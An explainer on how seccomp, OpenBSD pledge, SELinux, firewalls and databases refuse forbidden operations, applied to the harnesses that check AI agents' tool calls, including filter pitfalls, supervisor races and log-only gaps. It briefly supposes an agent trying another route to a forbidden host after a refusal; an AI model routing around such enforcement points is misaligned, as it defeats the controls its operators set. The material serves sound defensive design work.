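# How operating systems, firewalls and databases refuse forbidden operations, and what carries over to AI agents

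## What can happen after a system forbids an operation

An operating system limits which files a program can open, a firewall limits which machines can exchange traffic, and a database limits which tables an account can read or change. Each restriction needs an enforcement point, a component that checks an operation before it takes effect and can stop it. When the check finds that an operation is forbidden, the system can end the program that made the request, return an error, send nothing, ask a supervisor, undo earlier work, or allow the operation and log it. Designers of operating systems, firewalls and databases chose among these responses long ago, not all in the same way, and developers of AI agents, in which a language model picks the actions, now face the same choice.

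The following example applies to all of these systems. A program has finished a weekly report and tries to upload it to an outside file-sharing host. The machine's policy contains an allow-list of the hosts the program may contact, and its only entry is the company's own storage server, so the upload is forbidden. The program is the requester, meaning the process, network client, database session or agent that attempts the operation.

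Linux has a mechanism called seccomp, in which a small filter inside the operating system inspects each request a program makes to it. A seccomp filter could end the uploading program immediately, or make its attempt to open a connection fail with an error number. A firewall could discard the connection request without a reply, leaving the program waiting until a timer runs out, or discard it and send back a notice of refusal, which makes the program fail at once. If the program also records each upload in a database table that its account has no right to change, the database returns a permission error, and some databases also cancel every other change the program made in the same batch of work.

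The file-sharing host doesn't receive the report in any of these cases. But the program may have ended, hung for two minutes, kept running normally with an error to handle, or lost an hour of database changes.

### Processes, packets and transactions

A process is a running program together with its memory. It cannot operate the disk or the network card itself, so it makes a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a service such as opening a file or a connection. *syscalls*, a page in the Linux man-pages reference manual, describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Uploading the report takes several system calls: one to create a network endpoint, `connect` to reach the remote host, and more to send the data.

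Programmers usually make system calls through wrapper functions in a library. Anyone who writes a filter has to know which system call each wrapper makes, and this can change. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the GNU C library's `open` function made the `open` system call until version 2.26, which switched it to `openat`. After that upgrade, a filter that forbade only the `open` system call would no longer have blocked the library's `open` function.

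When a system call fails, the wrapper returns −1 to the program and leaves a numeric error code in a variable named errno. Linux man-pages' *errno(3)* gives the name and wording for each code, including EPERM ("Operation not permitted"), EACCES ("Permission denied") and ENOSYS ("Function not implemented"). It also lists ETIMEDOUT for a connection that timed out and ECONNREFUSED for one that the other side refused. A single integer can't also convey the name of the rule, the reason behind it or a permitted alternative.

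The kernel can also interrupt a process with a signal, a numbered notification that arrives outside the normal flow of the program. Each signal has a default action, often to terminate the process. A programmer can usually replace the default with a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives, but according to Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, no process can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The signal relevant to refusals is SIGSYS ("bad system call"), which by default terminates the process and saves a copy of its memory for debugging.

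Network traffic travels in packets, small units of data that each carry a destination address, so a firewall can compare that address with the allow-list. A seccomp filter is worse placed. It gets the number of the system call and up to six arguments as raw numbers, and the argument of `connect` that identifies the destination is only a pointer to a place in the process's memory. Filters cannot follow pointers. The filter can therefore forbid the program to open any connection at all, but it cannot tell the storage server from the file-sharing host. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes a partial way round this, user notification, in which the kernel suspends the system call while another process, the supervisor, looks at that memory and decides the result. (The same page warns against enforcing security policy this way, for reasons that need a section of their own.)

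A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Aborting a transaction ends it and discards all its changes.

### How an agent makes a request

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to turn the text into actions, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses the common name for that software, the harness. With an agent in place of the program, the upload goes like this:

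1. The user asks for the report and for a copy that a client can download. The harness puts this request together with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The resulting text is the model's context, everything the model has to work from.
2. The model generates a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is a command shell and the argument is a command that would upload the file.
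3. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it or refuses it.
4. The harness appends the outcome to the context as text, whether that is the command's output, an error message or a notice of refusal.
5. The model generates again from the longer context. It may produce another tool call, which sends the loop back to the check, or a message to the user, which ends it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that matches parts of an AI agent to their equivalents in an operating system. Tools correspond to system calls, the agent's runtime (the harness) to the kernel, and the context to memory. The model corresponds to the user, an untrusted actor whose actions the system must check.

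The analogy is weakest in what happens after a refusal. An ordinary program responds to EPERM by running code that a programmer wrote in advance, and it takes the same branch every time. A model's next step depends instead on its training and the words in its context, including the wording of the refusal. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* reports that after a rejection message Claude "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". This is a vendor's description of its own product rather than a measurement. A different approach might mean saving the report on the permitted server or trying another route to the forbidden host.

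The harness can put any text into that message. A bare denial states only that the call was not carried out, while an explained denial adds the rule that the call broke or what would make the call permissible. In the interface that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, a tool result must identify the call it answers, but the content and the error flag are optional. A harness could therefore answer the refused upload with an empty, unflagged result. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so the model could not tell this refusal from a completed upload.

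An agent's request can also fail after it gets past the harness. If the harness has no rule about uploads, it runs the upload command as an ordinary process, which the kernel or the firewall may then stop. The model then sees only what the command printed, perhaps "Connection timed out", which doesn't indicate that a policy was involved. The tool the model picks can affect which enforcement point applies. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

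### Five questions to ask of any response

The responses differ in so many small technical ways that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

Forbidding an operation usually prevents it from taking effect, but not always. In log-only mode, the system records the violation and carries out the operation anyway, so the file-sharing host gets the report and an administrator gets a log entry. Under user notification, whether the operation takes effect depends on the supervisor. Even when the system blocks an operation, it blocks only the one that the enforcement point examined. If the program has a fallback, a second method that it tries when the first one fails, it may still send the report by another route.

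Whether a program keeps running after a refusal depends on how the system refuses. The program can continue after an error return, but not after its whole process is killed. Seccomp can also kill a single thread (one of several strands of execution within a process) and let the others carry on. According to the Linux man-pages entry on seccomp, this is likely to leave the process "in a permanently inconsistent and possibly corrupt state". Another option is a trap, in which the kernel blocks the system call and sends the program a SIGSYS signal. The program can keep running if it has a handler for that signal.

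When a system refuses an upload, the requester may learn nothing, or only that something blocked it, or that the host is missing from the allow-list, or that the company's storage server would have been acceptable. More detail helps an honest requester correct its request, but it also helps a hostile one work out the limits of the policy, which is the usual argument for saying little.

The system can also give the requester wrong information. Whoever writes a seccomp filter chooses the error number, which doesn't have to match the reason for the refusal. In a demonstration on the same manual page, a filter blocks a program from launching and returns error number 99, so the user sees "Cannot assign requested address", although the refusal had nothing to do with an address. In a false success, the system reports that an operation succeeded although it never happened. The manual gives the example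 of `setuid`, the system call a privileged program uses to give up its administrator rights. A malicious filter could make `setuid` return 0, the code for success, without executing it. The program would then go on to riskier work while still holding full rights. Linux prevents this attack by refusing filters from unprivileged processes unless they have first set an option that stops them from gaining privileges through the programs they launch.

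How a system refuses an operation affects who else finds out. When seccomp kills a process, the parent process can see from the exit status that it died from a SIGSYS-type termination. When seccomp returns an error instead, no one gets such a notice. The kernel's audit log records a kill if the administrator's list of loggable actions includes it. An error return must also be on that list, and it is logged only if the filter requests logging or the process is already being audited. With AI agents, the person who most needs to know about a refusal is often the user, who may see only the final message. Pirch and colleagues observe that how much of the transcript reaches the user depends on the communication channel and the configured level of detail. A refusal can therefore be in the model's context without the person who asked for the upload ever learning of it.

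Most responses leave earlier work in place. A killed process loses whatever it held only in memory, but the files it has already written remain. Only a transaction abort reverses earlier steps, and only those inside the transaction. If an agent's upload is refused at the tenth step of a task, the agent has usually changed things in the previous nine, and the refusal alone doesn't undo those changes. They could be harmless, such as a finished report on disk, but they could also leave a migration half completed.

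The table below lists nine responses. Two of them are firewall responses: a firewall can discard a request without replying (a silent drop) or discard it and notify the sender (an explicit reject).

| Response | Does the operation take effect? | Does the requester keep running? | What does the requester learn? | Who else learns of it? | What happens to earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | No | No | Nothing | Parent process; audit log | Memory lost, files remain |
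| Error return | No | Yes | An error number | Nobody, unless logging is on | Stays |
| Trap | No | Only with a handler | Which call was stopped | Parent, if the process dies | Stays, if the process survives |
| User notification | Supervisor decides | Yes, after a pause | Whatever the supervisor returns | The supervisor | Stays |
| Log-only mode | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Readers of the log | Stays |
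| Silent drop | No | Yes, after a wait | Nothing, only a timeout | Nobody, unless the firewall logs | Stays |
| Explicit reject | No | Yes | That the connection was refused | Nobody, unless the firewall logs | Stays |
| Transaction abort | No | Yes | An error message | Server log, if configured | Undone within the transaction |
| False success | No | Yes | That it succeeded, wrongly | Nobody, unless logging is on | Stays, with later steps built on an error |

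The table's cells show the typical outcomes, but several depend on configuration or on how the requester was written to handle failure. A program that doesn't handle errors may well exit when the system returns one, and the result looks much as if the system had killed it.

Log-only mode lets the report upload, while false success blocks it. At the moment of the call, the requester cannot distinguish either of them from an ordinary permitted upload, so neither gives a program or a model any reason to change what it does next.

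## Seccomp's return actions: kill, trap, error and log

Seccomp can carry out most of the responses in that table on its own, and the filter's author picks one for each system call. A single filter can kill a program that tries to load a kernel module, return an error when it tries to open a connection, and let it read files. A program can install a filter on itself, or a launcher can install one before the program starts. The kernel then runs the filter before every system call. Child processes inherit the filter, and no process can remove it.

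### What the filter receives and what it returns

When the uploading program calls `connect`, the kernel gives the filter a small read-only record. According to the Linux man-pages, the record contains the call's number and arguments, a code for the processor architecture, and the address of the instruction that made the call.

Filters receive an architecture code because call numbers depend on the calling convention. On a 64-bit x86 processor, number 42 normally means `connect`, but the processor also accepts calls under an older 32-bit convention, where 42 means `pipe` and `connect` has a different number. A filter that blocks number 42 without checking the architecture leaves the 32-bit `connect` available. The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls this omission the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

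Filters must check arguments with similar care. The `socket` call, which creates a network endpoint, takes the kind of network as a plain integer, so a filter can allow connections between local processes and refuse internet ones. But the filter receives all 64 bits of the argument, while the kernel uses only the lower 32. If the filter forbids only the exact value for internet connections, a hostile program can set a bit in the unused half so that the value no longer matches, and the kernel still opens an internet socket. Tricks like this are one reason the manual strongly recommends listing what a program may do rather than what it may not. An allow-list filter refuses the altered value because it matches nothing on the list.

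A filter cannot follow the pointer to the destination of `connect`. The kernel's developers keep this limit because it prevents time-of-check-to-time-of-use attacks. Suppose a filter could read the address, and the program has two threads. One thread calls `connect` with the storage server's address in memory. Just after the filter approves the call, the other thread overwrites the address with that of the file-sharing host, and the kernel connects there.

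So seccomp alone cannot express the company's allow-list of hosts. A programmer can get nearly the same effect by doing things in the right order: the program connects to the storage server first and installs its filter afterwards. In pseudocode, the filter looks like this:

```
for each system call:
    if architecture is not x86-64:         return KILL_PROCESS
    if number has the x32 bit set:         return KILL_PROCESS
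    if number is socket or connect:        return ERRNO, data = EPERM
    if number is on the needed-calls list: return ALLOW
    otherwise:                             return KILL_PROCESS
```

The x32 line covers a third calling convention, which shares its architecture code with ordinary 64-bit calls and differs from them by one bit in the call number. The program can keep sending data over its existing connection, but its attempt to reach the file-sharing host fails at `socket`, before it calls `connect`.

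The filter returns a 32-bit number. The upper 16 bits hold the action, and the lower 16 hold data whose meaning depends on the action. For the refused `socket` call, the filter returns 0x00050001, where 5 is the code for an error return and 1 is EPERM.

A process can have several filters, such as one installed by its launcher and one it installed itself. The kernel runs all of them on each call, newest first, and follows the strictest action they return. A new filter can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove them. If the launcher's filter returns an error for `connect` and the program's own filter allows it, the call fails. If both filters return errors with different numbers, the program gets the number from the newer filter.

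The actions, from strictest to most lenient, are:

| Action | What the process experiences | What the parent sees | Audit log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill process | All threads end at once | Exit status SIGSYS | Yes |
| Kill thread | The calling thread ends, the others go on | SIGSYS if it was the only thread, otherwise nothing | Yes |
| Trap | SIGSYS arrives; a handler runs or the process ends | SIGSYS if there is no handler, otherwise nothing | On request |
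| Error | The call fails with the chosen number | Nothing | On request |
| Notify | The call waits for a supervisor's decision | Nothing | On request |
| Trace | The call waits for a tracer, or fails with ENOSYS if there is none | Nothing, unless the parent is the tracer | On request |
| Log | The call goes ahead | Nothing | Yes |
| Allow | The call goes ahead | Nothing | Never |

In the last column, "yes" means that the action is logged if it is on the administrator's list. "On request" means that the filter must also have logging enabled. A trap can therefore end a program without leaving a seccomp entry in the log.

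After a seccomp kill, the exit status contains SIGSYS rather than SIGKILL, the signal Linux uses to end processes when memory runs out. A job scheduler that finds SIGKILL might reasonably run the job again later, but if it finds SIGSYS, a filter almost certainly stopped the program, and a second run would end the same way.

A filter can also return an action that the running kernel is too old to support. The kernel treats any action it doesn't recognise as a kill, so the mistake doesn't let a forbidden call through. A program can check beforehand which actions are available.

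### When only one thread dies

Before Linux 4.14, a filter could kill only a thread, not the whole process. Threads share memory and use locks to take turns with it. If the filter kills a thread that holds a lock, nothing releases the lock, and every other thread that needs it waits forever. If the uploading program has one thread for network traffic and another for its window, killing the network thread may freeze the window. The parent process gets no notice, because the program's process still exists.

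QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, had a version of this problem. Lureau explains in *seccomp*, the note to an August 2018 patch, that QEMU kept running without the offending thread after a violation, and that libvirt, the software that manages QEMU processes, had no easy way to find out. Lureau changed the response to a trap, so that the default reaction to SIGSYS would end the whole program, but conceded that this "may not be the most secure solution". The program, or an attacker who controls it, can register a handler for the trap and keep running. Lureau's next *seccomp* patch made QEMU prefer the whole-process kill where the kernel offers it. Berrangé had to repair the whole-process kill in a later *seccomp* patch.

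libseccomp, a library for building filters, keeps the old meaning, so `SCMP_ACT_KILL` kills only the thread. A programmer who picks it because its name sounds strictest gets the action most likely to leave a process running with a thread missing.

### What a SIGSYS handler can do

The SIGSYS signal from a trap comes with the number of the call, the architecture, the address of the instruction and the 16 bits of data from the filter. A handler can use this to supply the result that the kernel didn't:

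1. The handler reads the call's number and arguments from the thread's saved registers.
2. It works out a result, either by itself or with the help of another process.
3. It writes the result into the register where the program expects the return value.
4. It returns, and the program resumes just after the system call.

The code that made the call needs no changes, which makes the method useful for large programs that weren't written to run in a sandbox. According to the sandbox documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, a handler can log the call and return an error, emulate the call, or pass it to a broker, a separate process that performs it and sends the result back.

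In the upload example, a handler would run inside the process, so, unlike the filter, it could follow the pointer and read which host the program is trying to reach. But an attacker who has taken over the process also controls the handler, so the broker has to make the decision. It would take its own copy of the address, check that copy against the allow-list and open the connection itself.

Handlers can also make crashes more informative. One in Chromium deliberately crashes the process at a memory address equal to the number of the forbidden call. Crash reports already record the failing address, so developers get the number without any extra machinery. The handler prints the number to the program's error output too. *www-client/chromium-37.0.2062.120* (Arabadji, 2014), a bug report to the Linux distribution Gentoo, has the resulting line, "seccomp-bpf failure in syscall 0290", in its title.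 Gentoo's developers closed the report as needing more information. The number identifies the call, but a developer still has to find out which part of the browser made it and whether the browser needed it.

Firefox reuses Chromium's handler and adds a rule for calls that its policy can answer only with ENOSYS. According to a comment in Mozilla's source code, the process crashes on such a call so that developers get a crash dump and can fix mistakes in the policy. The code always logs the process, the thread, the call and its arguments in these cases, but it kills the process only if a crash-on-error switch is on. Otherwise the call fails, so the same violation can crash one copy of Firefox but not another.

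Trace gives similar powers to an outside process, a tracer that uses Linux's debugging interface. The tracer can let the call through, substitute a different call, or skip it and make up the return value. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel didn't run the filter again after the tracer had finished, so a confined process that was able to trace another could get a forbidden call past the filter. Linux 5.0 added user notification, which lets a supervisor decide without using the debugging interface.

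### An error number of zero

The kernel doesn't check that a filter's error number stands for an error. If the number is 0, the blocked call returns 0, which means success for many calls, including `connect` and `setuid`. A filter that returns 0 for `setuid` is enough to produce the false success behind the `setuid` attack.

If the filter returns zero for `connect` without running the call, the uploading program continues as if it had a connection, then fails when it tries to send the report, with an error about a broken or missing connection. Whoever investigates will probably start with the network. `openat` normally returns the number of the newly opened file, and 0 is usually standard input, so after a fake success the program would read from the keyboard instead of the file. `fsync` forces data onto the disk, so a database that got a false zero from it would confirm records that a power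 cut could still erase.

When two filters both return an error, the kernel uses the error number from the most recently installed one. A later filter can therefore replace an existing EPERM with zero, which leaves the call blocked but gives the program no way to tell.

### Kill the program or return an error?

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like operating system, by default kills a program that attempts an operation it hasn't declared. Its `pledge` call divides operations into about three dozen groups, and a program declares early which groups it will need. A program that calls `pledge("stdio rpath", NULL)` promises to do only basic input and output and to read files. If it then tries to open an internet connection, which requires the promise `inet`, the kernel kills it. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* says the kernel does this with a SIGABRT signal that the program cannot catch and, if possible,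 leaves a core file, a copy of the program's memory for debugging.

One reason to kill a process rather than return an error is that many programs and libraries ignore the return values of calls that almost never fail. If such a call does fail, the program continues in a state that no one designed or tested, perhaps with privileges it was supposed to drop, and an attacker may be able to exploit that state. Killing the process also limits an attacker who already controls it to one forbidden attempt. If the filter returned errors instead, the attacker could keep trying calls and learn a little more from each about what the filter permits.

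OpenBSD's developers also like crashes because people notice them. The BSDCan talk *Adventures in OpenBSD pledge* (2018) had the subtitle "SIGABRT is your friend". OpenBSD's slides *eurobsdcon2017 pledge* (2017) describe a series of defences that make strange operations "fail-closed (crash now)". Developers will fix a crash they see in testing, but they may release a program without noticing that it has lost a feature.

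Even so, OpenBSD added an exception in December 2017. If a program includes `error` among its promises, a violation returns ENOSYS instead of killing it. In the message that accompanied the change, *pledge()'s 2nd argument becomes char execpromises*, Theo de Raadt (2017) barred the use of `error` in programs that run with another user's rights, reasoning that they may ignore return values and continue in an inconsistent state. According to the manual, the exception is for cases where a parent program sets promises for a child that it starts, since the child's author may have had "a different idea" about what it would need.

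(Under `error`, OpenBSD even tells one deliberate falsehood. If such a child calls `pledge` to ask for more than its parent allowed, the kernel ignores the request and reports success.)

A change to QEMU shows why returning an error can be better than killing the process. Mesa, a graphics library, tries to tie some of its threads to particular processor cores for speed. It can carry on if this fails, but QEMU's *seccomp* filter killed the whole virtual machine as soon as Mesa tried. A patch in March 2019 made the filter return an error for this group of calls instead. Its author argued that an attacker who abused them could "merely" slow other processes down, which is less serious than starting new processes or changing user identities.

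Five years later, *seccomp* (Berrangé, 2024), a patch from January 2024, made the same change for the more serious group, returning EPERM for the calls that start new processes. The patch concerns an Nvidia graphics library that tries to start a helper program to load a driver. Berrangé called this "a dubious thing to do" and thought the filter should block it. But the library continues without the helper if it gets an error, and the kill prevented that. In Berrangé's view, the level of protection stays the same.

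That last claim is true of the call itself, which fails either way. It is less true of an attacker inside QEMU, who can now try to start a process, fail, and try something else. QEMU's developers accepted that risk because otherwise a user would lose a running virtual machine, and everything unsaved in it, over a driver the machine could do without.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had predicted this kind of trouble. *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) quotes his 2011 objection to letting programs filter individual calls. If a program blocked the wrong one, he wrote, "You just made it impossible to do a modern graphical application". Both of QEMU's exceptions came from graphics libraries.

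Much of the disagreement comes down to who wrote the policy and who wrote the code that broke it. With `pledge`, a program's author normally declares its needs, so a violation means a bug or an intruder, and killing the process makes sense. In QEMU, the violations came from other people's libraries, which made calls that the filter's developers didn't know about. On OpenBSD, the `error` promise covers the same situation, where parent and child programs have different authors. Kees Cook (2015), in *evolution of seccomp*, counts it as an advantage of seccomp that a launcher on Linux can filter a program that was never adapted for it. He also admits that the policy and the program can then stop matching. An ordinary software update can then cause a violation, and killing the process would be a harsh response.

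A seccomp filter can set a different action for each system call. The filter in the upload example returns an error for `socket` and `connect`, which the program may well attempt and can run without, and uses the kill action for any call nobody foresaw. Chromium takes this approach furthest, running special handlers for some calls and crashing on others. Setting actions call by call requires someone to know how the program reacts to each refusal, and Cook suspected that this granularity was why so few Linux programs had adopted seccomp by 2015.

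*Porting OpenBSD pledge() to Linux* (Justine, 2022) describes a version of `pledge` built on seccomp in which a violation returns only the error number EPERM to the program instead of killing it. For ordinary programs, a small helper library inside the process also prints a message telling the person at the terminal which promise the program would have needed.

### Recording violations without blocking them

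A developer who wants a strict allow-list has to find out which calls a program makes. If the filter kills the program at the first unlisted call, the developer has to add that call and run the program again, repeating this for each missing call. Seccomp's log action needs far fewer rounds because the kernel records each unlisted call and then lets it proceed. The Linux kernel documentation recommends the action for this purpose. However, if the administrator's list of loggable actions doesn't include "log", the kernel allows the calls without recording them.

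Even a complete log covers only what happened during the recording. A program that rotates its log files once a week makes calls on that day that a recording on any other day would miss. The calls a program makes also depend on the machine. Programs often read the clock without a system call, through code that the kernel places in their memory. On hardware where this shortcut doesn't work, the same program makes a system call instead, which the recorded list may lack.

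SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux security modules that enforce policies from outside the program, have similar modes. In permissive mode, SELinux checks every access against its policy and records those it would have denied, but lets them through. An administrator can switch the whole machine or only one category of process to this mode. AppArmor's complain mode applies per program, but rules that explicitly deny something still block it. Both modules' records are more informative than seccomp's because they include the file or kind of network access involved, not just a call number. Both come with tools that turn these records into new rules (`audit2allow` for SELinux, `aa-logprof` for AppArmor).

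If the program in the upload example contacts the file-sharing host while an administrator is recording with one of these tools, the log lists network access as something the program needs. If the administrator then accepts the suggested rules without reading them, they permit the upload that the policy was meant to stop. If an attacker got in before the recording began, the rules would also permit whatever the attacker did during it.

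The other danger is that the temporary setting becomes permanent. Switching to permissive mode quickly fixes an application that a policy has broken, and once the application works, nothing reminds anyone to switch back. The policy is still loaded and the log still fills with denials, so someone who checks only those two things may think the machine is protected. The log is the only sign that the policy would have stopped anything, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

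### Seven developers and a watchdog

Alhindi and Hallett believe their paper is the first usability study of seccomp. They spent several months recruiting seven developers who had already written code with it. Each received about $250 for a 90-minute session. In the main task, they had an hour to confine a 115-line C "watchdog" program that checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, writes the result to a log file, and renames the file when it grows beyond 200 bytes. The developers could use any documentation or tools and thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards they filled in a standard usability questionnaire and sketched their ideal sandbox.

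Six of the seven developers produced a working filter. All six blocked everything by default and listed the calls to allow, but no two lists were the same, and they ranged from 9 calls to 27. This surprised Alhindi and Hallett, who had expected little variation for such a short program. The six added between 19 and 298 lines of code and ran the program between 8 and 30 times while developing their filters. Only one developer restricted the arguments of any call. None rearranged the program to open its files and connections before installing the filter, which would have allowed a stricter filter.

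Most of the developers began with `strace`, a tool that lists the system calls a running program makes, and two of them copied nearly all of its output into their filters. Since `strace` also records the calls that load a program and set up its memory, these two filters allowed 15 calls the watchdog didn't need. One of the 15 starts other programs, so an intruder could have launched any program on the machine.

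Two developers made the opposite mistake, which was harder to notice. They forgot to allow `exit_group`, the call a program uses to end normally. The watchdog makes this call only when something has gone wrong, so their versions ran fine in testing. But if a log file failed to open, the program would try to exit with an error code and its own filter would block the call.

To save time, one developer pasted the `strace` output into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which he noticed and changed to kill. The filter then killed the watchdog after a few rounds because it didn't allow `rename`. The `strace` recording had ended before the log file was big enough to need renaming. He found the missing call after a hint from the researchers, and took the longest of the six developers.

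Alhindi and Hallett describe their sample as tiny and do not claim that the numbers generalise. The developers also knew that someone was watching, and had an hour for work that they might otherwise have spread over days. But they all had seccomp experience and were working on a far simpler program than a browser or QEMU, so the difficulties would probably be no smaller in real projects.

Developers in the study also used the kill action to build and test their filters. Several ran the watchdog until it stopped with "bad system call", added the missing call to the filter and ran it again. Others deliberately made a forbidden call at the end to check that the program crashed. Both methods would have been harder with an error return, because the watchdog might have kept running despite the error.

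A kill is less helpful when the violation is rare. One developer had finished a watchdog program and was testing it further when seccomp killed it for calling `restart_syscall`, which appears nowhere in the program's code. The kernel uses this call internally to resume an interrupted sleep. The developer tried to reproduce the kill and couldn't.

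## Seccomp user notification: asking a supervisor to decide

User notification lets a seccomp filter pass a system call to a supervisor, a second process that can apply the company's allow-list of hosts, which the filter can't apply itself. The Linux man-pages call the supervised process the target.

### From notification to reply

The supervisor works through a file descriptor, a number by which a process refers to an open file, network connection or similar object. With the uploading program as the target, a request goes like this:

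1. The program installs a filter with an option that makes the kernel return a listening descriptor. It passes a copy of the descriptor to the supervisor, for instance over a local socket.
2. The program calls `connect` with the address of the file-sharing host. The filter returns the notify action, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without carrying out the call.
3. The supervisor reads a notification from the descriptor. It contains an ID for this request, the number of the sleeping thread, and the same record that the filter received.
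4. The supervisor opens a special file through which Linux exposes the target's memory, follows the pointer, and copies the destination address.
5. It checks with the kernel that the ID is still valid, meaning that the target still exists and is still waiting in that call.
6. It replies with the ID and either a return value, an error number or, since Linux 5.5, a flag that means "continue".
7. The kernel wakes the thread.

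The supervisor can answer with a return value, which makes the call appear to succeed, or an error number, which makes it appear to fail. The kernel doesn't run the call in either case, so the manual calls both results "spoofed". If the supervisor answers "continue", the kernel runs the call as if the filter had allowed it.

The manual's demonstration program uses all three replies. Its target tries to create directories with `mkdir`. If the path begins with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports the outcome. On success it returns the length of the path, so the target receives 6 for `/tmp/x`, where a real `mkdir` would return 0. If the path begins with `./`, the supervisor replies "continue" and the kernel creates the directory. For any other path, the supervisor returns the error "Operation not supported".

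The listening descriptor belongs to the filter rather than to one process, so notifications from the target's child processes arrive on the same descriptor. The kernel suspends only the thread that made the call, so the target's other threads keep running while the supervisor decides.

### Handing over an open file or connection

Some system calls return a file descriptor for the caller to use. If the supervisor opens a file on the target's behalf, the descriptor is valid only in the supervisor's own process. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can install a copy in the target and then reply with the copy's number. If a signal interrupts the target between those two steps, the target is left with an open descriptor whose number it never received. Linux 5.14 added a way to install the copy and send the reply in one step.

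For `connect`, the supervisor instead copies a descriptor from the program. It uses the `pidfd_getfd` system call to duplicate the descriptor for the program's unconnected socket. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so when the supervisor connects its duplicate, the program's socket is connected too. The supervisor then replies with 0, which this time reports a real success.

The supervisor can connect the socket to a different host from the one the program requested. *Seccomp Notify* (Brauner, 2020) suggests that it might do this for security reasons, or because the program doesn't know the network's layout. In the upload example, the supervisor could connect the program to the company's storage server and return success. The uploaded report would stay inside the company, but the program would have no sign that it had reached a different machine, and might then send the client a link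 that doesn't work.

### When no supervisor answers

If no supervisor is listening, the call fails with ENOSYS, "Function not implemented". According to the Linux man-pages, this happens if the process that installed the filter never requested a listening descriptor, or if the descriptor has since been closed. In the `mkdir` demonstration, the supervisor exits after replying to a request for the path `/bye`. This closes the descriptor, so the target's next `mkdir` fails with ENOSYS.

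This default blocks the operation and lets the program continue, but the error number is misleading. A developer who reads "Function not implemented" will probably suspect an old kernel before a crashed supervisor.

The default also doesn't apply to a supervisor that is running but stuck. The protocol has no time limit, so the thread sleeps until a reply or a signal arrives. A crash can have the same effect if another process still holds a copy of the listening descriptor, because the kernel then treats the listener as present. The likeliest holder is the target itself, which received the descriptor first and should close it after passing it on. (The kernel closes it automatically if the target launches another program.)

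Keeping a supervisor running is a practical burden. *seccomp notifications* (2020), a post about container software, describes the need for a permanently running process as the main difficulty. A talk at the 2025 conference All Systems Go! described using notifications to run a file-sharing service for virtual machines without special privileges. The speakers found this the simplest option they had considered, and its main constraint was the resilience of the monitoring process.

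### Requests that go stale

A signal can interrupt a thread while it sleeps, waiting for the supervisor's reply. The kernel then runs the program's signal handler and may return to the program with the call unfinished. The supervisor is not notified and can detect the interruption only by checking the ID or when its reply fails.

The manual describes a possible failure with `mount`, the call that attaches a file system to a directory. The supervisor receives the request, opens the target's memory and confirms that the ID is valid. A signal then interrupts the call, and the target reuses the memory that held the path. The supervisor reads from the old address, gets arbitrary bytes, and passes them to its own `mount`. The ID was still valid when the supervisor checked it. The manual therefore requires the supervisor to check again after every read, before it uses the data.

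Thread numbers can go stale as well. If the target exits and Linux gives its number to a new process, a supervisor that opens the memory file by number gets the new process's memory. The ID check detects this too, as long as the supervisor runs it after opening the file.

A signal can interrupt the target's system call after the supervisor's last check but before the supervisor performs the operation. If this happens during a `mkdir`, the supervisor creates the directory, but its reply fails because nothing is waiting for it. If the program has asked Linux to restart interrupted calls, the supervisor receives a second notification for the same `mkdir`, tries again, and reports that the directory already exists. The program gets an error even though its own request created the directory. For an upload or a payment, the second attempt might repeat the operation, so a supervisor would need some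 record of what it had already done.

A supervisor performing a slow operation may keep waiting after the target has abandoned the request. If it is waiting for an incoming connection on the target's behalf, for example, it may hold a network port that the target needs to reuse. The manual suggests using a separate thread to keep checking whether the request is still valid. A supervisor can also get stuck if it requests the next notification after the target has exited, because the kernel returns no error. To detect the exit, it has to watch the descriptor for an end-of-file condition.

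### Why "continue" cannot enforce the allow-list

It would seem natural for the supervisor to read the destination, compare it with the allow-list, and reply "continue" if the host is on it. This fails because the kernel reads the address from the program's memory again when it resumes the call. In the following timeline, an attacker controls two threads of the uploading program:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Supervisor | Address in memory |
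|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `connect` and sleeps | Runs | Receives the notification | Storage server |
| 2 | Sleeps | Runs | Copies the address and finds it on the list | Storage server |
| 3 | Sleeps | Overwrites the address | Prepares its reply | File-sharing host |
| 4 | Sleeps | Runs | Replies "continue" | File-sharing host |
| 5 | Wakes, and the kernel connects it | Runs | Waits for the next request | File-sharing host |

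This is the same check-to-use race that keeps filters from following pointers, but the attacker now has far more time. Thread A sleeps until the supervisor replies, which could take several seconds if the supervisor asks a person. Checking the address again just before replying would only shorten the gap. A single-threaded program can also be vulnerable, since another process may share its memory or have permission to write to it.

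The safe alternative is for the supervisor to connect the socket itself, using the address it copied:

```
request = next notification
address = copy of the destination in the target's memory
socket  = duplicate of the target's socket
if request ID is no longer valid:   drop the request
if address is not on allow-list:    reply with EPERM
otherwise:
    result = connect(socket, address)
    reply with result
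```

Thread B can still overwrite the address in the program's memory, but the kernel never reads it again. Refusing the call is also safe, because the kernel then doesn't run it and never reads what the attacker writes afterwards.

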